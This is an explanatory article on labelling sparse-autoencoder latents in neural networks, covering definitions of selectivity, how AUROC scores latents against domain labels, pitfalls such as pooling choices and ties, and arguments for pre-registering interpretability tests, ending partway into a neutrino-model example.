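# Testing whether a neural network feature is selective for a domain: pre-specified hypothesis tests and exploratory labelling

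## What it means to label a feature and call it selective

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Much of the work involves naming internal units. A researcher notices that a unit responds to legal contracts, or to the Golden Gate Bridge, and records that as the unit's meaning. Other people then rely on the name. An engineer who uses a "harmful requests" unit to detect such requests, for instance, will miss any that don't activate it.

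Researchers label units in two ways. They can choose a domain, such as medical text, and then test whether a unit separates it from everything else, or they can look at the inputs that activate a unit and then name it. Both methods use the unit's activations on a set of inputs, and both produce a label that combines several claims.

### From neurons to latents

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. A neuron is one position in a layer, and its activation is the number the network computes there for a given input. A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens, and each neuron has one activation per token. The activations at one point in the network form a vector, x, with hundreds or thousands of entries.

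Labelling neurons one at a time mostly fails, although it would be the simplest approach. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) inspected 50 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, and found that they typically activated in several unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is that the network represents more independent concepts than it has neurons. Such a network cannot give each concept a direction at right angles to all the others, as Knauer and Rodner (2026) explain in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*. It can, however, give them nearly perpendicular directions, and a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many of those, with some interference between concepts. Researchers call this arrangement superposition, and under it a single neuron helps represent many concepts.

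A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the mixing. It has an encoder, which turns x into a longer list of numbers z, and a decoder, which rebuilds x from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each z_j is a latent, and d_j is its direction in activation space. Training brings the reconstruction x̂ closer to x while penalising activity in z, so that only a few latents are above zero for any one input. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Their reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the latents left up to 35% unexplained.

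The method works on any network with activations. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) applied it to a model that reconstructs neutrino paths from flashes of light in Antarctic ice. They rewrote 256 activations as 1,024 latents and used a hard limit, rather than a penalty, to keep an average of 16 active per event.

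An SAE is trained without labels, so its latents have only numbers, and names such as "medicine" or "bridges" have to come from another source. Many papers use "feature" both for a latent and for the property it is supposed to represent. Using "latent" for the unit and "feature" for the property avoids much confusion, because it is often disputed whether the two match.

### Three claims inside one label

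Suppose latent 4,211 is labelled "medical text". A reader will probably take this to mean that the latent fires on medical text (sensitivity), that it doesn't fire on other text (specificity), and perhaps that the model uses it when dealing with medicine. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 passages are medical, and that a latent fires on 90 of those and on 99 of the other 9,900. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 99%, but its precision, the share of the passages it fires on that are medical, is only 48% (90 of 189). A researcher who accepted the label "medical" because of the sensitivity and specificity would come to doubt it after browsing the activating passages. For a given sensitivity and specificity, precision is lower when the domain is rarer.

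Papers define these terms differently. Templeton and colleagues define "specificity" as the concept being reliably present when the latent is active, which is closer to precision. They measured it by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activations of each of four latents on a scale from 0 to 3. Strong activations fitted the proposed names very well, but weak ones fitted less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. A label can therefore be accurate only for a latent's high activations, and any statement that a latent "fires" on something implicitly depends on a choice of cutoff.

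Sensitivity gets less attention, since a list of activating examples doesn't include the inputs that the latent missed. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) showed a language model some texts that activate a latent, had it write ten more of the same kind, and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. Among 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 (about 6%) responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. These failures don't seem to be due to poor generated texts. Human judges, who didn't know which texts were which, rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, against 83% for genuine activating texts. Most of these latents therefore respond fairly reliably, but the sample leans towards simple and frequent latents because the method had to discard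 nearly four fifths of those initially sampled.

Testing the claim that a model uses a feature requires a different experiment from testing what the feature responds to. Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that fired on a misspelled variable name in Python. It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme and on a division by zero, but not on misspellings in ordinary English, and they named it "errors in code". To test whether the latent affects the model's output, they forced it to a high value while the model was reading correct code, and the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. They noted that they had not shown the latent to cover every kind of coding error, so the sensitivity claim remained open.

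### What "selective" can mean

Papers often summarise the claims about response with the word "selective", which machine learning took from neuroscience. In *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992) recorded 216 neurons in a motion-sensitive area of the brain of rhesus monkeys while the animals judged which way a field of noisy dots was drifting. These cells were direction-selective, meaning that they fired more for one direction than for the opposite one. From each neuron's spike counts, the team calculated the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well an observer could tell the two directions apart using that neuron's responses alone. Most of the neurons were about as good at the task as the monkey. Selectivity in this experiment was a comparison between two directions of motion, on a display tuned to each cell's preferences, and did not imply that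 the cell responded to nothing else.

In a later, broader comparison, *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from epilepsy patients who had electrodes in place for medical reasons. They tested whether a cell could distinguish one person or object from all the other pictures shown. The best-known cell fired at seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and at almost none of the other 80 pictures. Its ROC area was 1.00, higher than the area for any of 99 random sets of seven pictures. However, this perfect score depends on which pictures count as pictures of Aniston. The cell did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt, and the analysis counted those as outside the category. Including them would have lowered the area. A cell could also pass the test while responding to other images. The paper's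 supplement, Quian Quiroga's *Invariance of Single Cells in Human MTL*, describes a cell for the basketball player Kobe Bryant that did so and still qualified, with an area of 0.78.

In work on artificial networks the word now has at least five technical meanings.

One compares averages. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, use the class selectivity index,

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max} + \epsilon}$$

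where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that excites it most, μ_−max is its mean on the remaining classes, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The index runs from 0 to 1. It also picks the class by looking at the data, so a high value shows that the unit prefers *something*, without anyone having predicted what.

Selectivity can also be defined by how a latent ranks inputs. The AUROC is the probability that a random input from the domain activates the latent more than a random input from outside it, counting ties as half. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) defines selectivity as 2 × |AUROC − 0.5|, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. *Dynamics of mesoscale brain network during visual discrimination learning* uses the same formula for brain cells. Because the formula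 takes the absolute value, a latent that is less active on medical text than on other text can score as high as one that is more active.

Selectivity scores based on averages can disagree sharply with scores based on rankings. Suppose a latent has the value 10 on one in ten medical passages and 0 on all other passages. Its mean is 1 on medical text and 0 elsewhere, so its class selectivity index is 1, the maximum. Its AUROC is only 0.55, or 0.10 when rescaled, because nine in ten medical passages tie with the non-medical ones. A latent with the value 1.01 on every medical passage and 1.00 on every other passage has an AUROC of 1, but its class selectivity index is only about 0.005.

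A further sense asks what share of a unit's associations goes to one concept. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, measure the association I between neuron i and concept j by normalised mutual information (how much the activation reveals about the concept label) and define

$$\text{selectivity}(i,j) = \frac{I(i,j)}{\sum_{c} I(i,c)}$$

with the sum running over every concept on the list. The length of the list therefore matters. If a neuron has an association of 0.3 with medicine and 0.1 with sport, its selectivity for medicine is 0.75; add biology to the list, at 0.2, and the figure drops to 0.5 although the neuron is the same. The effect shows up in real data. In a model for hospital records, Knauer and colleagues got larger values with 24 broad diagnostic categories than with several hundred narrow ones, and put the gap down to the formula. With an earlier version of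 the measure, Knauer and Rodner found no neuron above 0.73, and so nothing like a "grandmother cell", the hypothetical neuron that responds to a single concept alone.

Selectivity has another meaning in research on probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict a label from a network's activations. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed measuring it as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task, where the labels are random and the probe can succeed only by memorising them. A large difference suggests that the activations contained the information and the probe did not simply memorise the labels. A probe can be selective in this sense even if no single latent is selective in any sense. Knauer and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang for their own term, although the two formulas have almost nothing in common.

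Finally, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, define selectivity by intervention. They force up the latent that goes with concept i, record the change Δ in the log-odds of each concept in the model's later activations, and compute

$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta_i|}{\sum_{j \neq i} |\Delta_j|}$$

A high value means that the push changed the intended concept and little else. Pushing a latent often fails to have this effect, even when the latents look cleanly separated when judged by correlation.

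Only this last measure concerns what happens when a latent changes. The others describe association relative to different baselines: the remaining classes, inputs outside the domain, other concepts on a list, or random labels. The claim "this latent is selective for medical text" is incomplete unless the reader knows which measure it refers to.

### Two routes to a name

A researcher can start with a domain and look for latents that are selective for it, or start with a latent and look for a name that fits. In the first case, the researcher defines a domain such as "medical text", collects passages labelled as inside or outside it, chooses a metric, and calculates how well latents separate the two groups. This is a hypothesis-driven test if the researcher also fixes the threshold and the controls before seeing any result. In the second case, called exploratory labelling, the researcher gathers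 the inputs that activate a latent most and describes what they share. A language model now often writes this description.

SAEBench, a common set of tests for SAEs, includes both pre-specified tests and exploratory labelling. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the sparse probing test starts from attributes such as language or profession and measures how few latents are needed to classify them. The automated interpretability test starts from random latents. One language model writes a label for each latent, and a second uses the label to predict whether the latent will fire on new examples. This prediction step is a real test of the label, even though the label came from exploration.

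Exploratory labelling can also mean searching a list of candidate features for the best match. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial data with 16,384 known features, assigns each latent to the true feature that matches it best, and then scores the latent as a detector of that feature. No such list exists for real text, and a latent may represent something that nobody thought to write down.

Researchers who choose the domain first no longer search through possible names for a latent, but they still search through many latents for ones that fit the name. *VFUSE* (2026) starts from a single property of proteins, virulence, and computes an AUROC for each of 12,288 latents. Some will score well by chance, so the analysis corrects for false discoveries. A high score can also mislead when it isn't due to chance. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ranked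 the latents of an SAE for Google's Gemma-3-4B by AUROC to look for reasoning latents, and kept the top 100. Particular tokens drove 95 of them to at least some degree. The latents did separate reasoning text from other text, but "reasoning" was mostly the wrong name for what they responded to.

Most projects combine the routes. Beattie and colleagues started with the butterfly subspecies they wanted to tell apart and ranked latents by how well they separated them, but they had to look at the images to learn which patch of wing a high-ranking latent responded to. Quian Quiroga and colleagues looked first and tested later. They showed about 94 pictures in a morning session to find which ones excited any cell, then presented three to eight new views of each of those in a later session.

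Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues made this order of work a rule. They divided a million simulated events into separate sets, used one set to find latents associated with a physical concept, and checked those latents on another, because some of the 1,024 latents will match a concept by chance. Their strongest latent separated bright, clean events from dim, noisy ones with an AUROC of 0.91 on the new events. When they compared only events with similar brightness, pulse counts and direction, the AUROC fell to 0.79, which was still enough to pass. None of the latents that had seemed to track the direction a neutrino came from passed the same comparison. They call a latent a "candidate" if it has only shown an association, "validated" if it passes the checks on new data, and "causal" only if removing or altering it changes a particular output of the model.

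## How AUROC scores a latent against a domain label

An AUROC compares a latent's activations on inputs inside the domain with its activations on inputs outside it. Computing one requires a domain label and one activation value for each input, but no trained classifier, because the activation serves as the score. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.91 for their strongest latent.

### One number per input

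A latent has an activation on every token, but the label usually belongs to the whole passage. Image models raise the same problem with patches, the small squares into which they cut an image. Researchers therefore pool the activations, usually by taking their mean, their maximum, or the mean of the K largest. One formula covers all three:

$$s^{(K)} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} z_{(i)}$$

Here z_(1) is the latent's largest activation on the input, z_(2) the next largest, and so on. Setting K to 1 gives the maximum, and setting it to the number of tokens gives the mean.

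The choice of pooling method can reverse how two passages rank. Suppose a latent has the value 8 on a drug name in a 100-token medical passage, 0 on the other 99 tokens, and 0.1 on every token of a 100-token recipe. The recipe has the higher mean (0.10 against 0.08), but the medical passage has the higher maximum (8 against 0.1) and the higher top-4 mean (2 against 0.1). Mean pooling therefore favours latents that respond mildly throughout a passage, while maximum pooling favours those that respond strongly to a word or two. With maximum pooling, however, a single stray activation can put a passage at the top of the ranking.

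Maximum pooling also favours long passages. A latent that fires at random on one token in 1,000 will fire in about 10% of 100-token passages and about 86% of 2,000-token ones. If the medical passages are longer than the others, the latent will seem to respond to medicine. To limit this problem, *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) cut nearly all passages to between 300 and 500 tokens. *VFUSE* matched virulent and harmless proteins for length and confirmed that length alone gave an AUROC below 0.55.

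Papers differ in how they combine a latent's activations into one score per example. Beattie and colleagues took the maximum over the patches of each butterfly photograph. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models, took the maximum over tokens, and *VFUSE* used the mean.

Comparisons of pooling rules haven't shown that any one rule is clearly best. *PoolBench* tested 19 rules on 17 concepts in three language models. The best rule averaged an AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the common practice of using only the last token. For detecting false statements in model answers, *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found that the maximum beat the mean in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by about 0.02 AUROC on average. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token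 worked best for detecting environmental content, and the maximum for social and governance content. All three studies fitted a detector to labelled data after pooling, so their results may not apply to single latents.

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 77 labelled images to find the single latent, out of 18,432 in an SAE for an image generator, that best separated nude from non-nude pictures. That latent had an AUROC of 0.980 on 118 new images. Each image had 1,024 patches, and five values of K from 4 to 1,024 all selected the same latent, with AUROCs of 0.979 or 0.980. The choice of K would make little difference if this latent is almost inactive outside the relevant part of the picture, since averaging in more zeros shrinks every image's score by the same factor.

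### From a threshold to a curve

With one number per input, the researcher can pick a threshold and count the latent as firing on every input at or above it. The true positive rate (sensitivity) is the share of domain inputs on which the latent fires, and the false positive rate (one minus specificity) is the share of other inputs on which it fires. Lowering the threshold step by step raises both rates from 0 to 1.

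Suppose four medical passages have pooled activations of 3.0, 2.1, 0.4 and 0, and six non-medical passages have 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.

| Threshold | Medical passages at or above it | Other passages at or above it | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
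| 0 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 1 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, with straight lines joining the points. The AUROC is the area under this curve. In this example, the area is 0.083 up to a false positive rate of one sixth and 0.729 beyond it, for a total of 0.81. A latent unrelated to the label would follow the diagonal, with an area of about 0.5.

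### Counting pairs

The same number comes from comparing every medical passage with every other passage. With n₁ inputs in the domain and n₀ outside it,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\#(s_{in} > s_{out}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\#(s_{in} = s_{out})}{n_1 n_0} = \frac{U}{n_1 n_0}$$

The example has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The medical passages at 3.0 and 2.1 each score above all six non-medical passages, and the one at 0.4 scores above five. The medical passage at 0 scores below the non-medical passage at 0.5 and ties with the five at 0, which counts as 2.5 pairs. The total is 19.5, so the AUROC is 19.5/24, or about 0.81. In the *D-Scope* test, 35 nude and 83 non-nude images make 2,905 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.980 means the latent misranked the equivalent of about 58 pairs.

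The numerator U is the Mann-Whitney statistic, which statisticians have used since the 1940s to test whether one group tends to have larger values than another. It has a shortcut that avoids listing the pairs. Rank all the inputs together from lowest to highest, give tied inputs the average of the ranks they occupy, add up the ranks R₁ of the domain inputs, and subtract:

$$U = R_1 - \frac{n_1(n_1+1)}{2}$$

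Here the six zeros share rank 3.5, so R₁ is 10 + 9 + 7 + 3.5 = 29.5 and U is 29.5 − 10 = 19.5. With 10,000 inputs on each side, computing U from ranks requires sorting 20,000 numbers instead of making 100 million comparisons.

The Mann-Whitney test also gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the latent were unrelated to the label. There are 210 ways to choose which four of the ten passages are medical, and 13 of them give a U of 19.5 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 0.06. An AUROC of 0.81 on ten passages is therefore weak evidence. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) use this test in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* to screen labels for neurons in image models. For one neuron, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while the labels they chose using their method all had p-values below 0.005.

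With many inputs the problem is reversed, and trivial differences become significant. If a latent is unrelated to the label and ties are rare, its AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}$$

With 10,000 inputs on each side, the standard error of a chance-level AUROC is 0.004, so a nearly useless latent with an AUROC of 0.52 is almost five standard errors from chance. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* therefore required a minimum AUROC of 0.6, a minimum difference in means, and a p-value below a set limit after correcting for the number of latents tested.

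### Ties

Ties matter because most SAE latents are exactly zero on most inputs. Some definitions give ties no credit. Bykov and colleagues count only the pairs in which the domain input is strictly higher, which on the ten passages gives 17 of 24, or 0.71 instead of 0.81. Under this rule, a latent that never fires would score 0 instead of 0.5, and anyone who read a low score as reversed preference would mistake it for a perfect detector of non-medical text. The rule probably did little harm in their own work, because they studied ordinary neurons, whose activations are seldom exactly equal when averaged over the image.

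Ranking code can cause a worse error. A plain sort gives tied inputs different ranks, often in file order. If the medical passage at 0 comes before the other zeros, the AUROC of the example is 0.71, and if it comes after them it is 0.92. A latent that never fires would score a perfect 1 if all the medical passages came last. *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (2026) describes such a case. The researchers looked for latents that separate the two readings of ambiguous pictures, such as the duck and the rabbit, and seemed to find many more for one reading than for the other. When they changed one line of code to use average ranks, the imbalance disappeared, along with a set of "phantom" features.

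### Latents that are usually off

Ties also limit how high a sparse latent can score. Suppose a latent is either on, always at the same value, or off. It is on for a share r of the domain and a share q of everything else. A random pair of inputs, one from each group, then has four possible outcomes:

- Only the domain input activates the latent, with probability r(1 − q), which counts as 1.
- Both inputs activate it, with probability rq, which counts as ½.
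- Neither does, with probability (1 − r)(1 − q), which also counts as ½.
- Only the outside input activates it, with probability (1 − r)q, which counts as 0.

Adding these up gives

$$\text{AUROC} = r(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[rq + (1-r)(1-q)\right] = \frac{1+r-q}{2}$$

The earlier latent that fires on 90% of medical passages and 1% of the others would score 0.945. Unlike average precision, this score does not depend on how rare medical passages are. Under maximum pooling, the latent that fires at random on one token in 1,000 would score about 0.88 if every medical passage had 2,000 tokens and every other passage had 100.

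A latent that fires on 20% of medical passages and on nothing else scores only 0.60. AUROC would rank it below a latent that fires on 90% of medical passages and half of all other passages, which scores 0.70.

SAEs produce many latents that are precise but cover only part of a domain, because a larger dictionary often divides a broad feature among several latents, which is called feature splitting. Suppose "medicine" became five latents, for cardiology, oncology and so on, each firing on a different fifth of medical text and nothing else. Each would score 0.60, while a detector that fired whenever any of the five did would score 1. A low AUROC can therefore mean either that a latent has little to do with the domain or that it represents part of the domain very accurately. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* uses a minimum AUROC of 0.6, which excludes any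 latent that fires on fewer than a fifth of the domain inputs, however specific it is.

It therefore helps to report other metrics alongside the AUROC. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues give each latent's firing rate and its enrichment, which is the share of domain inputs among the latent's highest activations divided by their share among all inputs. If medical passages are 10% of the data and a latent fires on a fifth of them and nothing else, its enrichment among the passages it fires on is 10, the maximum.

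Real latents also vary in strength when they are on. Let A be the AUROC among only those inputs, in either group, on which the latent fires. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1+r-q}{2} + rq\left(A-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

In the ten-passage example, r is 3/4, q is 1/6 and A is 2/3, which gives 0.79 + 0.02 = 0.81. For a latent with r = 0.2 and q = 0.01, the last term can't exceed 0.001, so its AUROC depends almost entirely on how often it fires rather than how strongly. This is a drawback when a label fits only the strong activations, as with the Golden Gate Bridge latent.

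Dense latents, by contrast, fire on nearly every input, so r and q are both close to 1 and the AUROC is close to A, which depends only on activation strength. A dense latent can score high from a tiny but consistent difference in activation, or low despite a clear trend in its averages if individual inputs vary widely around that trend. In the neutrino model, one dense latent's mean activation rose steadily with the total light in an event, with a trend score of 0.92 out of 1. But across individual events in one of the test sets, its rank correlation with total light was only 0.05, and it didn't cleanly separate bright events from dim ones.

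### What the score does not depend on

AUROC depends only on which of two inputs has the higher activation, or whether they tie. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) proves that any strictly increasing transformation of the activations leaves it the same. A latent with values of 300, 210, 40 and 0 on the medical passages and 50, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0 on the others would also score 0.81. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) scored three differently scaled versions of the same coordinates and got identical AUROCs. Researchers can therefore compare latents with very different typical activations, but they can't tell from the score whether the gap between the groups is large enough to matter to the rest of the network.

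To leave AUROC unchanged, a change of scale has to come after pooling, unless the pooling is by maximum. For example, a passage with activations 9, 0 and 0 has a higher mean than one with 2, 2 and 2, but a lower mean if the researcher takes square roots before averaging.

Setting small activations to zero creates ties, so it isn't a strictly increasing change either. If the SAE had zeroed every activation below 0.6 in the ten-passage example, the AUROC would have dropped from 0.81 to 0.75. The score thus depends partly on how the SAE enforces sparsity. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues retrained their SAE with other sizes and sparsity limits, each version had a counterpart of the bright-and-clean latent, but the AUROCs ranged from 0.84 to 0.99.

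AUROC also doesn't depend on the threshold that someone will eventually use, since the curve covers all of them. A latent that fires on 60% of the domain and nothing else scores 0.80, and so does one that fires on the whole domain and 40% of everything else. Used as an alarm, the first would miss 40% of cases but never give a false alarm, while the second would catch every case but go off on 40% of ordinary inputs. An engineer choosing between them needs the curve, or the two error rates at a stated threshold.

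### Direction and several domains

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the latent is less active on the domain than elsewhere. The rescaled form 2 × |AUROC − 0.5| ignores this direction, and for an on/off latent it equals the absolute difference between the two firing rates, |r − q|. Ignoring direction suited Beattie and colleagues, who could use a latent that responded to either of their two subspecies. *PEAK* (2026), which removes concepts from image generators, kept the direction because it needed latents that are more active on prompts for nudity. It computed an AUROC for each latent at each step of image generation to show when the latent separated the prompts.

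With several domains, researchers usually score one-versus-rest. They score a latent for medicine with law and sport among the negatives, then for law with medicine and sport among the negatives, and so on. Xiao and Wilson used 600 texts to choose one latent per class this way, scored it on 1,200 other texts, and gave each class equal weight in the average. Putting all the classes into a single curve gives a different number, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* points out, because it also compares scores across classes. The medical latent's value on one text would be compared with the legal latent's value on another, so the result would depend on each latent's scale.

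### How many independent inputs there are

Some researchers skip pooling and treat every token as an input. This produces a very large sample, but tokens from one document share a topic, an author and a vocabulary. In a transformer, attention also copies information from one token position to another. A latent may fire on "the" in a medical report because the preceding words were about surgery. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) takes its negative tokens only from samples that don't contain the concept, because unlabelled tokens in the other samples might have picked it up from their neighbours.

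Tokens from the same document are not independent, and this affects how precise a token-level AUROC is. Suppose a researcher has 50 medical and 50 other documents, each with 1,000 tokens. If all 100,000 tokens were independent, the standard error of an unrelated latent's AUROC would be 0.0018, and a score of 0.53 would be 16 standard errors above chance. If the latent had the same activation on every token in a document, the sample would effectively be 100 documents. The standard error would then be 0.058, and 0.53 would be only about half a standard error above chance. The true standard error lies between these two values, but the ordinary Mann-Whitney p-value is calculated as if all the tokens were independent. Pooling the activations to one number per document avoids the problem. A researcher who wants to keep token-level scores can instead estimate the standard error by resampling whole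 documents, or get a p-value by shuffling the labels between documents.

Whole inputs can be related too. Of the 118 test images in *D-Scope*, 78 came from 20 scenes, which the team had generated with and without nudity and with two random seeds each. Proteins from one evolutionary family resemble each other, so *VFUSE* compared a random division into training and test sets with one that kept similar proteins together. When similar proteins were kept together, the AUROC of a classifier trained on the raw activations of an early layer fell from 0.72 to 0.59. The paper's Mann-Whitney test for single latents treats every protein as independent, so its p-values are probably too small.

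## The case for naming the domain before looking at the features

The main argument for choosing the domain first is that an AUROC supports a label only if the latent could have scored badly and the researcher would then have dropped the label. Supporters treat "latent 4,211 responds to medical text" as a hypothesis, and they want the researcher to state, before computing anything, which result would refute it.

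Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, made this argument about single neurons. Researchers often displayed the images that excited a neuron most, or an image optimised to excite it, and inferred from them what the neuron detected. Leavitt and Morcos objected that these researchers seldom said what they would expect to see if the inference were wrong. They compared visual inspection to a Rorschach test because it can reinforce what the viewer already believes. They accepted intuition as a source of hypotheses, as long as researchers then tested them.

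*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) suggests that researchers ask how likely their method would be to reveal that a hypothesized mechanism is absent. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. Checking whether a latent fires on some medical passages is a weak test because many latents unrelated to medicine would pass. Requiring it to distinguish medical passages from biology articles of the same length with an AUROC of at least 0.80 is much more severe. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adds the practical point that people can reliably correct a claim about a model only if some observation could show it to be wrong.

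A test can have a threshold set in advance and still be too easy to pass. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical thresholds before analysing a small network that checks brackets. One limited how far the network's outputs could differ from those of the algorithm it was meant to implement. The difference was 1.74 times the limit, and McCann reported a failure instead of relaxing the claim. McCann acknowledges that the other three thresholds were almost impossible to miss on that network, because the description being tested came from the network's own weights. They became real tests only when McCann applied the description to networks with different random starting points, where it failed.

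### What to fix in advance

A researcher testing for selectivity has to make at least eight decisions. The table gives an example of each for a "medical text" latent.

| Decision | Example | What a researcher could do if it stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Domain definition | Clinical notes and medical journals, but no veterinary text | Redraw the boundary of "medical" around the passages that activate the latent |
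| Contrast class | Biology and chemistry articles | Swap in easier negatives until the score is high |
| Latents searched | All 16,384 latents at one layer | Search more layers and SAEs, and report only the best latent |
| Pooling | Maximum over tokens | Try several rules and keep the most flattering one |
| Metric | AUROC, with ties as half | Switch to precision or enrichment when the AUROC disappoints |
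| Threshold | At least 0.80 | Decide afterwards that 0.68 is "strong" |
| Controls | Match on length, source and writing style | Drop the control that the latent fails |
| Data splits | Choose the latent on one set of documents and score it on another | Score the latent on the passages that selected it |

Psychologists call open choices like these researcher degrees of freedom. Suppose a researcher tests a latent that has nothing to do with medicine, trying every combination of four contrast classes, three pooling rules and two metrics. If each of the 24 analyses had an independent 5% chance of looking significant, at least one would do so 71% of the time. The real figure would be lower because analyses of the same latent overlap, but readers who see only the best result can't calculate it.

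Using separate data for selection and estimation can protect against several of these problems. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) chose their latents and tests on 7,063 prompts, computed every estimate on 1,755 others, and disclosed that they picked their illustrative example afterwards.

### Public registration and private rules

A researcher can write these decisions down privately or register them in public. Public pre-registration comes from clinical trials. Researchers post their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on an open platform that records the time, then follow the plan as closely as they can and report any departures (*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, 2023). Psychology adopted the practice after many of its published findings failed to replicate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*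 (2025) argues that interpretability needs methodological safeguards of its own. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer found in *Preregistering NLP research* (2021) that people rarely discussed pre-registration in research on language technology.

Private rules still restrain an honest researcher, but readers have to take them on trust. Many AI papers fall between private rules and public registration. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) uses "pre-registered" for predictions saved to a local file, with no outside registry. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) puts its plans online with digital fingerprints of the files, and acknowledges that a later deposit can't prove when the plans were written. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026)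 relies on version-control dates. It also describes a script meant to block publication of any result without an earlier plan, but reports no evidence that the script was ever active.

Nobody seems to have counted how many interpretability papers use either practice. The closest evidence is an audit by Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. None of the ten papers they examined included a full test that could have falsified the assumptions behind its causal claims, though three included a partial one. They picked the papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so the result is weak evidence about the field as a whole. It also isn't direct evidence about pre-registration, since researchers can register a plan and still leave their assumptions untested.

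Some studies have committed to hypotheses, analyses or forecasts in advance, including several from 2026. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of SAE directions, froze its hypotheses, threshold and analysis before anyone inspected the measurements, and published the full version history. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) releases its plan with its code. Xiao and Wilson made 36 forecasts about SAEs before training them. For *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the researchers wrote down in advance what they would conclude from null and unfavourable results, and they had to report two verdicts they would have preferred to avoid.

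*HiPACE* (2026) shows how preregistration helps readers. It studies feature absorption, in which a latent for a broad concept does not activate on cases that a more specific latent covers. The preregistered measure gave a correlation of +0.41, although the researchers had predicted a negative one. They traced this to the differing sizes of their concept families, then developed a new measure on part of the data and froze the procedure before scoring the rest. Without the preregistration, readers would probably not have learned that the final measure was a second attempt.

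### A million neutrino events

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues give the fullest example of a domain-first test on SAE latents. They say they fixed each rule before the evaluation it applied to, but they mention no public registration.

Their model, PolarBERT, condenses the light pulses from each event in the IceCube detector into 256 numbers. A small output network, the direction head, uses only those numbers to estimate where the neutrino came from. The events are simulated, so the researchers knew the true directions.

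They divided the events into five sets with no overlap, using 75% to train the SAE, 10% to choose its size and sparsity, 7% to look for candidate latents, 6% to check the candidates, and 2% for interventions. They chose the SAE's settings without using physical labels, so they could not tune it to produce the latents they hoped for.

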